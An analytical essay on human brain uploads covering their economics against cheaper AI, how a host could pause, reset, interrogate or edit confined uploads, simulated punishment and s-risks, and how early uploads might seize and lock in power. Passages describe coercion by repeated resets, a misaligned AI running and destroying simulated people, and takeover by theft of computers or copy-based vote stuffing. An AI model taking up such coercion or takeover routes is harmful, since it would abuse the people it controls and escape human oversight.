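| Biological worker | $50 an hour | $150 |
| Upload on present chips | $40,000 an hour | $120,000 |
| Upload in Hanson's model | $2 an hour | $6 |
| AI model | $10 to $30 per million tokens | 3 to 9 cents |

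If the AI wrote thirty times as many tokens while working the problem out, the memo would cost between 90 cents and $2.70, still less than the $6 for the upload. The comparison assumes that the AI's work is as good as the upload's, which won't be true of every task. But the AI costs so much less that an employer could have it write many drafts and pay a human to pick one. Hardware that could run an upload for $2 would also make the AI much cheaper.

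Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) analyses an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. Wages approach the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo argues that average wages would still be higher than before if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources.

That optimism doesn't extend to uploads. Suppose that an AI needs k chip-hours to do an hour of human work, an upload needs u, and a chip-hour costs p. The wage is then kp and the upload's running cost is up, so the upload can support itself only if:

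up ≤ kp, and therefore u ≤ k

Cheaper chips don't help an upload compete with AI, because they reduce the hardware cost of both in the same proportion. An upload would currently need about 20,000 chips. If a large AI model needs 8 to 16, the same hardware could run 1,250 to 2,500 models. *Replication Ethics* suggests that engineers might make an emulation much more efficient, but they could apply the same skill to AI, without having to preserve anyone's memories. A biological worker needs no chips to run her brain, so she keeps her whole wage, although it may not cover her food and rent.

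A few uploads could still sell something that depends on who they are. Fans might pay to hear a particular singer, or a family business might want its founder's advice. Uploads whose customers would accept any human would have to compete with biological people, who would charge far less than $40,000 an hour. The rest would earn nothing and have to live on property, charity or a legal entitlement.

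### Rationing time

All these ways of living lead to rationing. In Hanson's working society, employers ration by running a copy for as long as a task lasts, then deleting it, pausing it or retiring it to a slower speed. An upload without work depends on her own savings or on how much running time somebody else will buy for her.

At $2 an hour, running an upload at living speed costs $17,520 a year. If investments return 3 per cent a year after inflation, she needs $584,000 to run forever on the income. With $100,000, she could afford to run for about four hours a day, or continuously at roughly a sixth of living speed. Either way, she would experience about ten days for every two months outside.

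Running an upload more slowly reduces her cost per outside year, but if cost is proportional to speed, a subjective year still costs $17,520. The real saving comes from interest. At a thousandth of living speed, an upload costs $17.52 per outside year, which the income on $584 would cover. Hanson considers slow retirement cheap for this reason, and a kind host could offer it to every copy otherwise facing deletion. But a retiree's day would last almost three outside years, so a war or a bankruptcy could end her life after a few weeks of her own time.

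Slowing uploads down also saves only so much, because an upload's memory takes up space however slowly she thinks. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest uploads would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle guess of one ten-billionth. At the middle speed, an upload would experience about a year over the current age of the universe. Below the slowest speed, storage becomes the main cost.

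Those estimates depend on memory being cheap. In the 20,000-chip design described earlier, memory determines how many chips an upload needs, so slowing her down would free none of them. The host would save money only by moving her data to disks and letting uploads take turns on the chips.

Charity would probably be irregular. Relatives might pay for an upload to run one weekend a year, and their children might later stop paying. A legal entitlement is safer as long as the law fixes the amount of running time and not just the budget. A fund of $17.5 billion a year could run a million uploads at the speed of a living person, but if each made one copy, everyone would get half as much time. A state that promised full-time life to every copy would therefore have to limit copying. If it promised full-time life only to each original person, that person's copies would have to share the time. When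 nobody pays, storage is cheap and sounds kinder than deletion, but an unemployed upload can't earn the money to restart while she is in storage, so she might stay there indefinitely.

### What the results depend on

If copying is cheap, a few uploads willing to be copied are enough to push wages down to subsistence. Even if 99 out of 100 lawyers refuse to make copies that would earn less than $20, the hundredth can make enough to fill the market. Suppose instead that uploads can't be copied for some technical reason, so each new worker needs a separate scan. If 400,000 people volunteer, they join the original 100,000 lawyers to make 500,000, and the wage falls only to $10. The uploads themselves keep the $8 above their running cost, because nobody can replace them.

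A legal cap of 500,000 lawyers would produce the same wage, but the $8 would go to whoever held the permits. An upload who owned her permit could live well, but if hosts owned the permits, they could raise the rent to $10 and leave her at subsistence. Hanson expects caps and minimum wages to drive work to other countries or to hidden copies. The incentive would be large because an illegal copy could do $10 of work for $2.

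Monopoly wouldn't raise uploads' incomes by itself. A company that owned all the hardware could run half a million lawyers, charge clients $10 an hour and pay the uploads only what it took to run them. But it could also afford to be generous. In Hanson's competitive market, a host that gave its uploads sixteen hours off each day would have to charge $6 for every hour they worked, and would go bankrupt because its rivals charged $2. The monopolist could give its uploads the same free time and still make $4 for each hour they worked.

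## What a host can do to people in a simulated environment

A monopolist that gives its uploads sixteen hours off each day can also take those hours back, and the uploads could do little to stop it. A host controls the computation that makes up an upload's mind, not just movement and food as a jailer does, so it has powers that no prison has ever had.

### The host's powers

A host sets an upload's running speed by deciding how much computing power to give it. At 1,000 times the speed of a living person, an eight-hour night when the office is empty lasts about 333 days for the upload.

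| Running speed | Eight hours outside | A week between inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 29 seconds | 10 minutes |
| 5 | 40 hours | 5 weeks |
| 1,000 | 333 days | 19 years |
| 1,000,000 | 913 years | 19,000 years |

The hardware described earlier would run uploads at about five times living speed, so the last two rows need very different machines. Even at five times, uploads whose supervisor leaves at six on Friday evening and returns at nine on Monday morning would spend 13 days with nobody to answer a complaint. At 1,000 times living speed, they couldn't hold a phone conversation with a living person, because a sentence that takes five seconds to say would take them 83 minutes to hear.

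Slowing an upload down can harm her too. If a host ran her at a thousandth of living speed, a 30-day deadline for a legal appeal would pass in what felt to her like 43 minutes, so the host could keep her from appealing in time without forbidding the appeal.

A host can pause an upload, who can't object while paused and later resumes where she stopped, even mid-sentence. If the host also sets the clock in her simulated room to hide the gap, she could miss a trial at which she was due to give evidence and have no way to tell.

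A reset goes further, because it undoes everything that has happened to an upload since her last backup. Suppose a host wants a bank password from one of the uploads of Nora, the dying woman in the earlier example. It tries threats, tricks and a faked call from her sister, and resets her after each failure so that she meets every attempt as if it were the first. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 works is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 per cent. A human interrogator can also try 300 times, but his prisoner learns what to expect and might fall ill or die. Once the host has the password, one more reset removes the upload's memory of having given in.

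Resets could control whole societies in the same way. Karnofsky's FAQ on Cold Takes lists "digital resets", which could prevent certain changes altogether, as one reason a civilisation of uploads could be so stable. A host could return a town to Monday morning whenever a protest began, and keep a list of who had started it.

A host that can copy Nora can make all 300 attempts at once, or threaten her with harm to her duplicates. The host can then delete the duplicates without leaving any bodies. If one copy of Nora is still running, the host can deny that anybody is missing.

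A reset easily removes recent memories, but removing one old memory and leaving the rest would be much harder, because many of the synapses that store it probably also store others. Desires might be easier to change, at least crudely, with the simulated drugs that Hanson imagined somebody testing on copies. If a drug removed an upload's wish to leave, she would not try to, and so would never find out whether she could.

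The host also supplies everything an upload sees and hears. A prisoner in a cell may hear traffic or smuggle out a note, but every message to or from an upload passes through the host's software. The host could forge news reports, letters or a lawyer's face. Impersonating Nora's sister convincingly would be harder, but the host could rehearse on copies of Nora until the impersonation fooled them.

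An upload can get good evidence that she is confined, for example if the host refuses her request to leave. But she can never prove from the inside that she is free, because a host that appears to let her out may have simulated the outside world too. Someone who can inspect the hardware has a much better chance of finding out whether she is confined.

### Confinement without cruelty

A government might confine uploads out of fear, since they could copy themselves onto other machines and look for software weaknesses faster than anyone could repair them. Officials might refuse them a live connection until someone had shown that they were safe. Uploads in quarantine could still work, study, make friends and send out text for a person to read first. They would probably know that they were confined, because officials would have little reason to hide it and replies would arrive late or with parts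 removed, but they might not know how to get out. Good behaviour inside is only weak evidence of what an upload would do outside, so the quarantine could last indefinitely unless officials decide in advance what counts as safe.

Scarcity could have a similar effect even if nobody were afraid. In *An Ecosystem for Emulated Minds*, Ulrich lists what a society of emulated people would need, including electricity, materials for hardware and a way to transmit signals. He imagines groups with conflicting needs. Uploads with mechanical bodies might want electricity to build roads, while a mind formed by merging many people might want it for more computing power. The losing side could end up with no robot bodies and very little running time. Its members could still talk to one another, but they would notice that months had passed outside between one of their evenings and the next morning.

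They could also check whether scarcity was the real reason for a restriction. By the earlier estimate, storing one upload's synapses takes 2.7 petabytes, while a letter takes a few kilobytes. A shortage can explain why a host runs people slowly or gives them plain simulated rooms, but it can hardly explain a ban on letters.

Other uploads might confine themselves. A religious community, for example, might choose destructive scanning, move into a private simulation and ask the host to block all outside news. If some members wanted to leave fifty years later, their bodies would be gone, their citizenship might have lapsed, and the company that knew how to move them to other hardware might have closed. Because life inside would not have changed, the members might not realise they were confined until somebody tried to leave. Regular trips outside would reveal the problem while there was still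 time to solve it. Cold Takes also describes couples who create a child by combining their minds. Children born in the simulation would never have agreed to the scan or the isolation.

### When somebody owns the copy

If a rule lets server owners run anything on their servers, the owner running an upload might be the person it was copied from. Cold Takes warns that people might make copies of themselves to experiment on or force to work. They might even publish the upload file, and anyone with a server could then make and abuse more copies.

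*Lena* by qntm (2021) is a short story, written as a dry encyclopedia entry, about a published file of this kind. In the story, a neurology graduate named Miguel Acevedo becomes the first person whose brain scan runs successfully. Courts later decide that he has no right to control how others use the file. People all over the world run it repeatedly for jobs such as driving and warehouse work. Each copy wakes pleased that the experiment has succeeded and eager to help, which makes it more useful than later uploads, most of whom panic. The entry describes a copy's working life in terms of how long it will "remain relatively docile".

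A copy in this position could refuse to work, work badly or ask questions, but it could not warn the next copy, which starts from the same file and has no memory of what happened. A copy's best evidence about its situation would be the date. It might realize that it had woken much later than it expected if a request was full of unfamiliar words, because the copies' knowledge of language and the world goes out of date as the decades pass in the story.

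In the story *Lena*, users have to secure an upload's cooperation every time they start one. One reader on the forum Hacker News finds this odd, since they could do it once and save the result. The reader takes this as a sign that the story is a parable about slavery and labour rights, and mentions that its author later published a post titled *"Lena" isn't about uploading*. That seems a fair reading, and the story is not evidence of what will happen. But the reader's technical point makes the prospect for real uploads worse, because a host could search once for the most obedient state and start every copy from it. None of the copies would remember how the host had produced that state.

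### Punishment

In *Enhanced punishment*, the philosopher Rebecca Roache considers how technology could make sentences more severe. She was responding to the murder of a four-year-old boy in England, for which his mother and stepfather received life sentences with a minimum of 30 years. One suggestion is to upload a convicted criminal and run the upload a million times faster than normal. The upload could then serve a 1,000-year sentence in about eight and a half hours, with a few more hours for rehabilitation.

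Roache says she does not advocate these methods. She doubts that anyone will ever settle the questions about identity well enough to use uploading as a punishment. If a scan only copies the murderer, the court would punish someone who remembers the crime but did not commit it, while the murderer died or went free.

She expects a simulated 1,000-year sentence to cost much less than keeping somebody alive that long. On present chips, at five times the speed of a living person, it would take 200 years and cost about $70 billion.

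The prisoner would at least know that he was confined and why, but he could probably do very little about it. Roache notes that British prisoners can use a complaints procedure. At a million times normal speed, however, a prisoner would wait nearly two years while an official spent one minute reading his complaint. If the host had put him in the wrong cell or the simulated heating had failed, he would serve decades before anybody corrected it.

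The New Atlantis criticised Roache's post for failing to raise a single ethical objection. That is too harsh for the current version, which calls the meaning of humane treatment debatable, but Roache edited the closing paragraph after publication. Commenters on the post made better criticisms. One argues that if the extra years were bad enough to count as a punishment, inflicting them would be psychological torture. Another points out that whips and racks already exist, and that Britain doesn't use them because it thinks the state should not cause that much suffering, whatever the criminal did. The same principle would rule out a 1,000-year sentence. Roache replies that there may be room to make the severest sentences more unpleasant without becoming inhumane. Perhaps there is, but a sentence more than thirty times as long as the present one would probably be inhumane.

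### Custody by a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI might keep uploads for any of the reasons discussed earlier, or to study them. In *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, Sotala and Gloor (2017) discuss Bostrom's scenario in which an AI creates conscious simulations of people, puts them in various situations to learn about human psychology, and then destroys them. Bostrom calls this mind crime. The people in such an experiment could do whatever it allowed, and might live quite ordinary lives until it ended.

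People in a simulated environment would have the least chance of discovering their confinement. A very capable AI could simulate friends outside, a sympathetic inspector or even a successful escape. An upload might become suspicious if she kept facing the same kind of decision, but that could also happen by coincidence in an unconfined life.

### How bad it could get

Digital minds could together suffer more than all the animals and people that have ever lived. A host could make a very large number of copies of uploads and run them so fast that they live through many painful years in a short time outside. An edited mind might also be able to feel worse pain than any living brain can produce.

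Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an outcome that would cause severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than has existed on Earth so far. Such an outcome could occur even if most people were happy. If there were 10^15 uploads and one in a thousand lived in hellish conditions, a trillion people would be suffering, about nine times the number of humans who have ever lived. Sotala and Gloor distinguish this from a net suffering outcome, in which, at some point in time, more people have mostly unhappy lives than mostly happy ones. In the worst net suffering outcomes, the unhappy also outnumber the happy among everyone who will ever live.

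Sotala and Gloor cite an estimate that one star could support 10^25 minds. A star like the Sun would then supply about 38 watts per mind, so the estimate assumes hardware nearly as efficient as a living brain. On present chips, an upload would need 14 megawatts, and the star could support only about 3 × 10^19 minds. That is still more than enough for an s-risk, but supporting that many would require a civilisation to surround the star with solar collectors.

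Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes suffering that is a side effect of some other goal, suffering that somebody intends, and suffering that occurs without anybody's intervention, as in nature. The suffering of overworked uploads would be a side effect. Hanson expects productive uploads to be happy, but Sotala and Gloor answer that this relies on competition happening to reward what is good for people. If anxious uploads turned out to work harder, competition would favour anxiety. Intended suffering could come from a society that keeps criminals alive in order to torture them, or from games whose conscious characters exist for players to hurt.

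One objection is that people are usually cruel because it is convenient, and stop when something cheaper comes along, as when machines replaced some forced labour. This objection is strong for uploads who work. If other AI can do the same jobs for a small fraction of the cost, employers have no reason to run miserable uploads, or any uploads at all. But the objection doesn't apply to victims whose suffering is the purpose, such as the criminals and the game characters. There may be far fewer hosts who want their victims to suffer, but because uploads are easy to copy, a single host could have a very large number of victims.

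In *Artificial Suffering*, Metzinger (2021) proposes a worldwide ban until 2050 on all research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. He argues that nobody should risk a large and irrevocable increase in suffering without very good reasons, and that we can't calculate this risk because we have no good theory of consciousness or of suffering. Policymakers could lift the ban early or extend it as they learned more. The ban would seem to cover most work on human uploading, because its supporters generally hope the upload will be conscious.

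Metzinger proposes four conditions that any system must meet in order to suffer:

- It is conscious.
- It has a conscious model of itself, so that a pain can be *its* pain.
- It can have states that it wants to end.
- It experiences those states as simply real, and can't step back and see them as representations.

Metzinger doesn't claim that the four conditions are sufficient for suffering. A faithful human upload that was conscious would meet all of them, because the person scanned did. In theory, a host could prevent suffering by removing one condition, for example by making the upload experience her entire self-model as a model. But he predicts that a human in that state would lose the sense of being a self, so the host would be removing Nora along with her pain.

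*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) objects that Metzinger's case is unsound as he formulated it and rests on a category error, a mistake it considers common in discussions of AI. Metzinger himself concedes that the research needed to prevent artificial suffering might be what first creates it, and that a better understanding of suffering would also help anyone who wanted to cause it. For uploads, the argument for a ban is strongest while nobody can tell a faithful emulation from a damaged one, and it weakens if experiments on small animals show how to avoid the damage.

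A more permissive approach would allow developers to create an advanced digital mind only if a series of small, function-preserving replacements could connect it to an ordinary human brain. By Chalmers's argument about the tomato, such a mind should have experiences much like a human's, so the developer could watch for the functional signs of human suffering and keep the mind out of those states. Uploads fit this approach better than other kinds of AI.

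A rule that the host must prevent suffering would require it to monitor an upload's mind constantly and step in whenever she was about to suffer, including from grief or anger. A host that followed the rule strictly might never let her learn that her sister had died, or might dull her resentment at being locked in.

### The good simulation

A well-run simulation could be better than the life most people have now. Nobody in it would have to be hungry, ill or old, and backups would protect people from accidents. Cold Takes describes virtual places that could be designed for living in and others for recreation, including places without gravity. Ulrich adds that emulated people could survive in the vacuum of space and on an Earth too hot for human bodies.

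Chalmers goes further in *Reality+* (2022), arguing that virtual worlds are real. On his view, virtual objects are digital objects that exist in a computer and have effects, so a person can see one without being under an illusion. Friendships, promises and work in a virtual world can be genuine, although a virtual kitten is not a kitten. He rejects the comparison with Nozick's experience machine because people in a virtual world can make real choices.

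If Chalmers is right, an upload who spends twenty years running a simulated theatre has really run a theatre, and her audience really laughed. That removes one common reason for thinking that uploads would lead empty lives. But the host can still delete the theatre and reset the audience, even if both are real.

Comfort may not be enough either. Sotala and Gloor report that people in slums are more satisfied with their lives than outsiders expect. They also cite research that links life satisfaction mainly to material prosperity, and how people feel to needs such as autonomy, respect and someone to count on in an emergency. If uploads are similar, those in a luxurious closed simulation might rate their lives highly and still feel worse than those in a plain one who could come and go.

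### Whether exit and outside checks are enough

An exit and outside checks are not enough to protect an upload. Defenders of simulated life can argue that the simulation itself is harmless and that the danger comes from lacking those two safeguards. Their argument does fit the definition of confinement used here.

Leaving is more complicated for an upload than for someone with a body, because she needs another machine to run on. Running her on present chips would cost about $40,000 an hour, so a right to leave is worth little unless somebody has paid for the next machine. Her new host would also have the same powers over her as the old one.

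Moving an upload normally means sending a copy and deleting the original file. If the old host secretly keeps and runs the original, one Nora wakes up free while another wakes up in the old environment, apparently having failed to leave. An inspector can easily confirm that Nora has arrived, but not that no other copy of her exists. The right to stop, which Cold Takes includes among the protections in its optimistic scenario, has the same weakness. A host that has promised to stop running anyone who asks could still start a backup made the day before the request.

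Being free to leave does not help an upload whose host has removed her wish to leave. An inspector who asks whether she wants to leave would also need to know what she wanted before, and whether she or her host changed her mind. Inspections would need to be frequent in the uploads' own time. If uploads ran at 1,000 times the speed of living people, a weekly visit would come about once every 19 years for them.

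The reply therefore needs additions, including limits on editing and running speed and some control over copies. Even then, the simulation is somewhat less harmless than its defenders suggest, because it lets the host hide the absence of an exit. An upload may walk through a door, travel for a week and still be on the same server, so it can't test its confinement the way a person locked in a house can by trying the door.

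### Prisons, asylums and company towns

Prisons are the obvious comparison. They have sentences, inspections and appeals, and a society that confined uploads could copy all of these. Roache lists what British prisoners receive by law, including food, clean cells, washing facilities, exercise and medical treatment. Most of these protect the prisoner's body. A host could provide virtual versions for almost nothing, and doing so would not prevent it from resetting a prisoner every evening.

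Roache also thinks that prison staff limit how harsh a prison can be, because they need prisoners calm enough to manage safely. A commenter on her post doubts this, since prisons with human staff have often been very cruel. The history of prisons supports this doubt, but guards see what happens, and some refuse orders or talk to journalists. A host needs no guards, and the few engineers who keep its servers running might never see the uploads.

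Mental asylums are a better guide to what could happen to complaints. In *Asylums* (1961), the sociologist Erving Goffman described them as total institutions, where people sleep, work and spend their free time in one place under one authority. Staff could treat a patient's protest as a symptom of the illness that had brought him there. Uploads could face the same treatment from people acting in good faith, because early emulations would contain errors. An engineer who saw Nora become furious might not know whether a faulty update rule had changed her or she had good reason to be angry, and could correct the anger either way.

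In a company town, the employer is also the landlord. George Pullman, who built railway carriages, owned the houses his workers rented near Chicago. After the financial panic of 1893 he cut their wages but not their rents, and in 1894 they went on strike. An upload's landlord would own the hardware she thinks with, so falling behind on the rent could stop her from thinking. She would also find it harder to strike, because the host could start a copy of her saved before the wage cut, whereas Pullman had to hire and train replacements.

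People who left these institutions could describe them. In 1908 Clifford Beers published an account of his treatment in American asylums, and it helped start a reform movement. A host, however, could reset an upload to the day she arrived before releasing her, and she would then sincerely tell the inspector that nobody had mistreated her.

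## Analysis of how early uploads could gain and keep power

Uploads who controlled their own hardware would have the powers that make a host so dangerous, and could use them to gain an advantage over everyone else. Several writers worry that the first such group, or the government or company behind it, could gain a permanent lead. At present costs, the first uploads would be far too few for that. The risk would be greater if emulation arrived after computing had become much cheaper, and it depends heavily on whether people can keep their computers secure.

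### Why the first uploads might matter

Anyone who wants to seize a government needs help from many people, any of whom might refuse, bargain or warn the authorities. An upload could instead fill the important posts with copies of one person she trusts, perhaps herself. Shulman's superorganisms would be the extreme case. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and made every member of the Politburo, the police and the army a copy of himself. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsider interfered.

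Speed would also help, because a team running at five times the speed of living people would have a month to work on a crisis while its opponents had six days. Its members would not age, so they could also wait for those opponents to retire or die. If each further scan cost tens of billions of dollars, whoever owned the scanning equipment could admit only people who already agreed with them.

Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* argues that fast hardware and repeated copying could turn even one uploaded brain into a vast population that humans would struggle to keep up with. It rejects Hanson's picture of humans living comfortably on their investments, because uploads that capable would probably find a way to take the income.

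Eth and Foust (2014) are more hopeful. They build four scenarios from two uncertainties: whether tiny probes will be able to collect data inside a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation will become cooperative or competitive. They consider moderately cooperative use the most likely outcome. The probes could also affect who gains power. A scan that patients survived would attract many more volunteers than one that killed them, so a single team would find it harder to fill the new society with its own people.

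### What fifty uploads could do

A projection based on AI 2027's forecast puts the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of about 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Nobody expects an upload by then, but the figure gives a sense of scale. Suppose that one organisation devoted 1 per cent of the stock, or a million chips, to uploads that needed 20,000 chips each:

1,000,000 / 20,000 = 50 uploads

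50 uploads × 5 times living speed = 250 subjective years per calendar year

If the uploads worked and rested as people do, they would do the work of at most about 250 people. A host that kept replacing tired copies with fresh ones could get about 2.2 million hours of work a year, equal to roughly 1,100 full-time jobs. Renting the chips would cost $17.5 billion a year.

The table shows how the result changes with the number of chips per upload, still assuming a million chips, a speed of five and $2 per chip-hour.

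| Chips per upload | Uploads | Subjective years per calendar year | Cost of a subjective year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | 25 | 125 | $140 million |
| 20,000 | 50 | 250 | $70 million |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | $35 million |
| 200 | 5,000 | 25,000 | $700,000 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 250,000 | $70,000 |

Fifty copies of Stalin could more than fill the Politburo, but they could not staff the police or the army, which MacAskill's example also requires. Their power would have to come from the posts they held, and other people would have to give them those posts. They would add little as a workforce, and this hardware could not run the vast population of fast thinkers described in Scientific American.

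If the cost fell a thousandfold, a subjective year would cost about as much as a professional's salary, and 50,000 uploads could handle most of a country's central administration. All the world's chips together could run five million uploads, enough to staff an army the size of Stalin's, although the soldiers would also need robot bodies.

The number of uploads the first successful team could run therefore depends heavily on the date of the breakthrough. One per cent of the estimated stock at the end of 2025 could have run nine uploads, and one per cent of the 2027 stock could run 50. If emulation arrived decades later, the team might be able to start thousands of copies on its first day, before anyone else could react.

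### Eckersley and Sandberg on computer security

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) reaches a similar conclusion about timing. Peter Eckersley was a computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. He and Sandberg think the risk probably depends on the order in which research advances, and that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because processors would still be slower and its effects would be more gradual.

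They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because more emulations would then be running from the start. If laboratories had already scanned 10,000 people when somebody worked out the update rules, emulations of many different people could start running at about the same time. If the rules came first, the first person scanned might have no rivals until the second scan was finished.

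Eckersley and Sandberg's other main concern is whether computer owners can keep control of their machines. If owners can, an upload who wants more copies has to buy or rent the chips, and Eckersley and Sandberg consider emulation comparatively safe. They expect emulation to be more destabilising for relations between states if thieves can easily take over other people's processors.

One of their scenarios is called "The Attacker Always Wins". Taken literally, it describes a world in which whoever attacks a computer eventually controls it. Emulation would be dangerous there. Suppose a company runs fifty uploads and a rival state breaks into its data centre. The state gains both the chips and the files, so it can copy the company's best people, question them and reset them until they cooperate. If one of them is a skilled hacker, her copies can break into more data centres, each of which can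 run more copies of her. Theft could then increase the number of uploads much faster than factories could build chips for them. Other governments might lose everything to whoever moved first, so they would have a reason to attack early or bomb the hardware.

The thieves could not keep their gains either, since others could rob them in the same way. The fighting might continue until one side had destroyed or disconnected every computer it didn't own. This scenario is therefore more likely to produce violent instability than an orderly takeover, though a permanent ruler might emerge at the end.

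Early uploads would be difficult to run on stolen chips, because each brain would be spread across thousands of chips that have to exchange messages constantly. If a program advanced the brain in steps of 0.1 milliseconds and waited 50 milliseconds at each step for replies from distant machines, the upload would run 500 times slower than a living person. Clever programming could reduce the delay, but a thief would need to take over a whole data centre to run an upload at full speed, and the staff would probably notice. An upload that needed only 20 chips could run on a few machines in one rack and be much harder to find. This is another reason to prefer that emulation comes early, while each upload needs thousands of chips.

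Eckersley and Sandberg apply the same reasoning to open research. If people can secure their computers, publishing the methods and software seems to make emulation safer, because several groups could start at about the same time and outsiders could check the programs for faults. If computers are unavoidably insecure, openness may make things worse, because everybody who can steal processing time also knows how to use it to run a mind. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively think good security is achievable, so they favour open scientific methods and free software.

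A later objection, made in *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, is that nobody can reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones, which would make dangerous capabilities available to AI researchers. If that is right, open work on emulation might produce advanced AI before it produced an upload, even if every computer were secure. In the LessWrong discussion of that piece, one participant objects only to neuroscience that noticeably reduces the protection humanity now gets from not knowing how the brain works. By this standard, tracing neurons in a fly would seem less worrying than discovering how human learning works. But emulation needs the brain's update rules, which are the part of neuroscience most likely to interest somebody building an AI.

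### How uploads could make their power last

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines a feature of society as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. The feature itself may keep changing. A group of uploads might rewrite the tax code every decade and still lock in who writes it. MacAskill adds that lock-in can exist even if the rulers are able to change course, as long as they are very unlikely to do so.

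Their main argument is about AI. As MacAskill retells it, a dominant government could write a constitution, train an AI to enforce it and give that AI control of the police and armed forces. The government would store copies of the AI in several places in case one was destroyed. If it doubted that later versions still followed the constitution, it could restart the original and ask. Two countries could use a similar method to enforce a treaty, if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty.

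A group of uploads could try the same thing with a person. It could save a copy of its founder and start that copy whenever members disagreed about what she had wanted. But unlike an AI trained to enforce a text, she might change her mind and side with the reformers. After fifty years she would also need a long briefing, and whoever gave it could influence her verdict. Officials could keep restarting her and presenting the case differently until she agreed with them, as the interrogator did with Nora. A restored founder may therefore do more to give the current leaders authority than to keep them faithful to her values.

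MacAskill's argument about immortality applies more directly to uploads. A digital ruler could stay in office forever, and she would have more reason to try because she would enjoy the benefits herself. But MacAskill notes that advanced medicine could have the same effect on people with bodies.

He also thinks that people will be able to choose their own beliefs and preferences, and that this is clearest for digital people. A religious zealot might make herself incapable of doubting her faith. A follower might make herself want to obey a certain teacher, and want to keep that desire, so that she would never choose to undo the change. The first uploads could probably manage only crude edits, but they could try these on copies and keep whichever version seemed most loyal.

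MacAskill expects most future beings to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences. A dictator could then have subjects who sincerely approved of him and did not need watching. Early uploads could not design human minds this way, but they could choose whom to scan and copy, which would narrow the range of opinion more slowly and less reliably.

If every running copy had a vote, elections would offer another route to power. Bostrom and Shulman warn that current human norms would not always be appropriate for digital minds, and one person, one vote is an example. With enough hardware to run 50 uploads at once, a host could start one copy after another on polling day, give each ten minutes to vote, and produce 3,600 votes in twelve hours. With the cheaper hardware that runs 50,000 uploads at once, the total would be 3.6 million, enough to decide many national elections. All the voters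 could come from one saved file, so they would probably vote the same way. This would work only if the law gave new copies a vote, so uploads could use it only where legislators had been careless or were already on their side.

An owner of all the hardware could hold power without winning elections, because it could refuse to run uploads that opposed it and charge its supporters whatever it liked. But even 50 uploads would need about 700 megawatts, so the owner would depend on a power station as well as a data centre, and an enemy could attack either. Scientific American points out that if uploads lived in a few giant cities, as Hanson proposes, a few large bombs could kill all of them.

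Good security would make such an owner harder to remove. MacAskill says that defence-dominance, in which holding territory or resources is much easier than taking them, could preserve a division of power indefinitely. Secure computers would have a similar effect on the ownership of hardware. Eckersley and Sandberg argue that computer security makes emulation safer, but it could also make an unjust distribution of chips more permanent. That is a reason to care who owns the chips before emulation becomes possible, though not a good reason to leave computers insecure.

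### Lock-in escape velocity

Rulers don't need to start with a plan for holding power forever. MacAskill suggests that a world government very likely to hold power for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

The rulers' chance of keeping power forever depends heavily on each period being safer than the last. Suppose the first period lasts 10 years, each later period lasts twice as long as the one before, and the rulers have a 10 per cent chance of losing power in each. Their chance of keeping power through the first ten periods, which total 10,230 years, is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. If the risk per period never changes, they will almost certainly lose power eventually. If the risk instead halves with each period, from 10 per cent to 5 and then 2.5, their chance of never losing power is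 about 81 per cent.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate that anyone predicting permanent rule has to believe the rulers will keep finding ways to reduce the risk for as long as they rule. MacAskill gives several reasons why advanced AI might make this possible, including better forecasts and an eventual end to disruptive inventions, but none of them depends on the rulers being uploads.

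### Copies may not stay loyal

Copying Stalin would not necessarily produce a loyal Politburo. Each copy would want power for himself, as Stalin did, and would remember how Stalin had dealt with possible rivals. A group of copies would work better if its members cared about a cause and didn't mind which of them led it. But MacAskill notes that people who seek great power are more likely to be narcissistic and manipulative, so the people best suited to forming a loyal group of copies might be the least likely to seize a government.

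Even idealists would diverge. Suppose that each of the 50 uploads has a 1 per cent chance of turning against the group in each subjective year. If the copies decide independently, the chance that at least one defects during the 250 subjective years they together live in a calendar year is 1 − 0.99^250, or about 92 per cent. Restoring them from backup often enough would lower the risk, but losing memories would be a serious problem for people trying to run a country.

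The copies' choices would not really be independent, because they started with the same mind. That could keep them united for a long time, but an argument that persuades one copy might also persuade the rest. An enemy who stole one copy's file could search for such an argument in private. A conspiracy of copies could then lose all its members in an afternoon, rather than one at a time as a conspiracy of different people might.

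### Rivals may catch up

The size of a lead depends on how fast the leader can grow. Suppose that two groups each double their number of uploads every D months, and that the second starts L months after the first with the same number. Once both are running, the leader's advantage is:

2^(L/D)

If the number of uploads doubles every month, as Hanson thinks it might in an upload economy, a six-month lead makes the first group 64 times as large as the second. But early uploads can multiply only as fast as somebody adds chips. The projected stock of chips grows from 40 million to 100 million during 2027, doubling about every nine months. At that rate, a six-month lead makes the first group only about 1.6 times as large, and a rival that starts with twice as many chips would overtake it at once.

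The second group might start soon after the first. If the first team published its update rules, the second would save years of experiments, and even in secretive projects, staff leave and files leak. The first team would have the best chance of keeping its lead if it could buy most of the world's chips before others understood what it had achieved. MacAskill expects a small lead to become decisive for AI whose growth keeps accelerating because it improves its own successors. Uploads would gain this advantage only if they could improve themselves or their hardware, and fifty people would not do that quickly.

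### AI may have settled everything first

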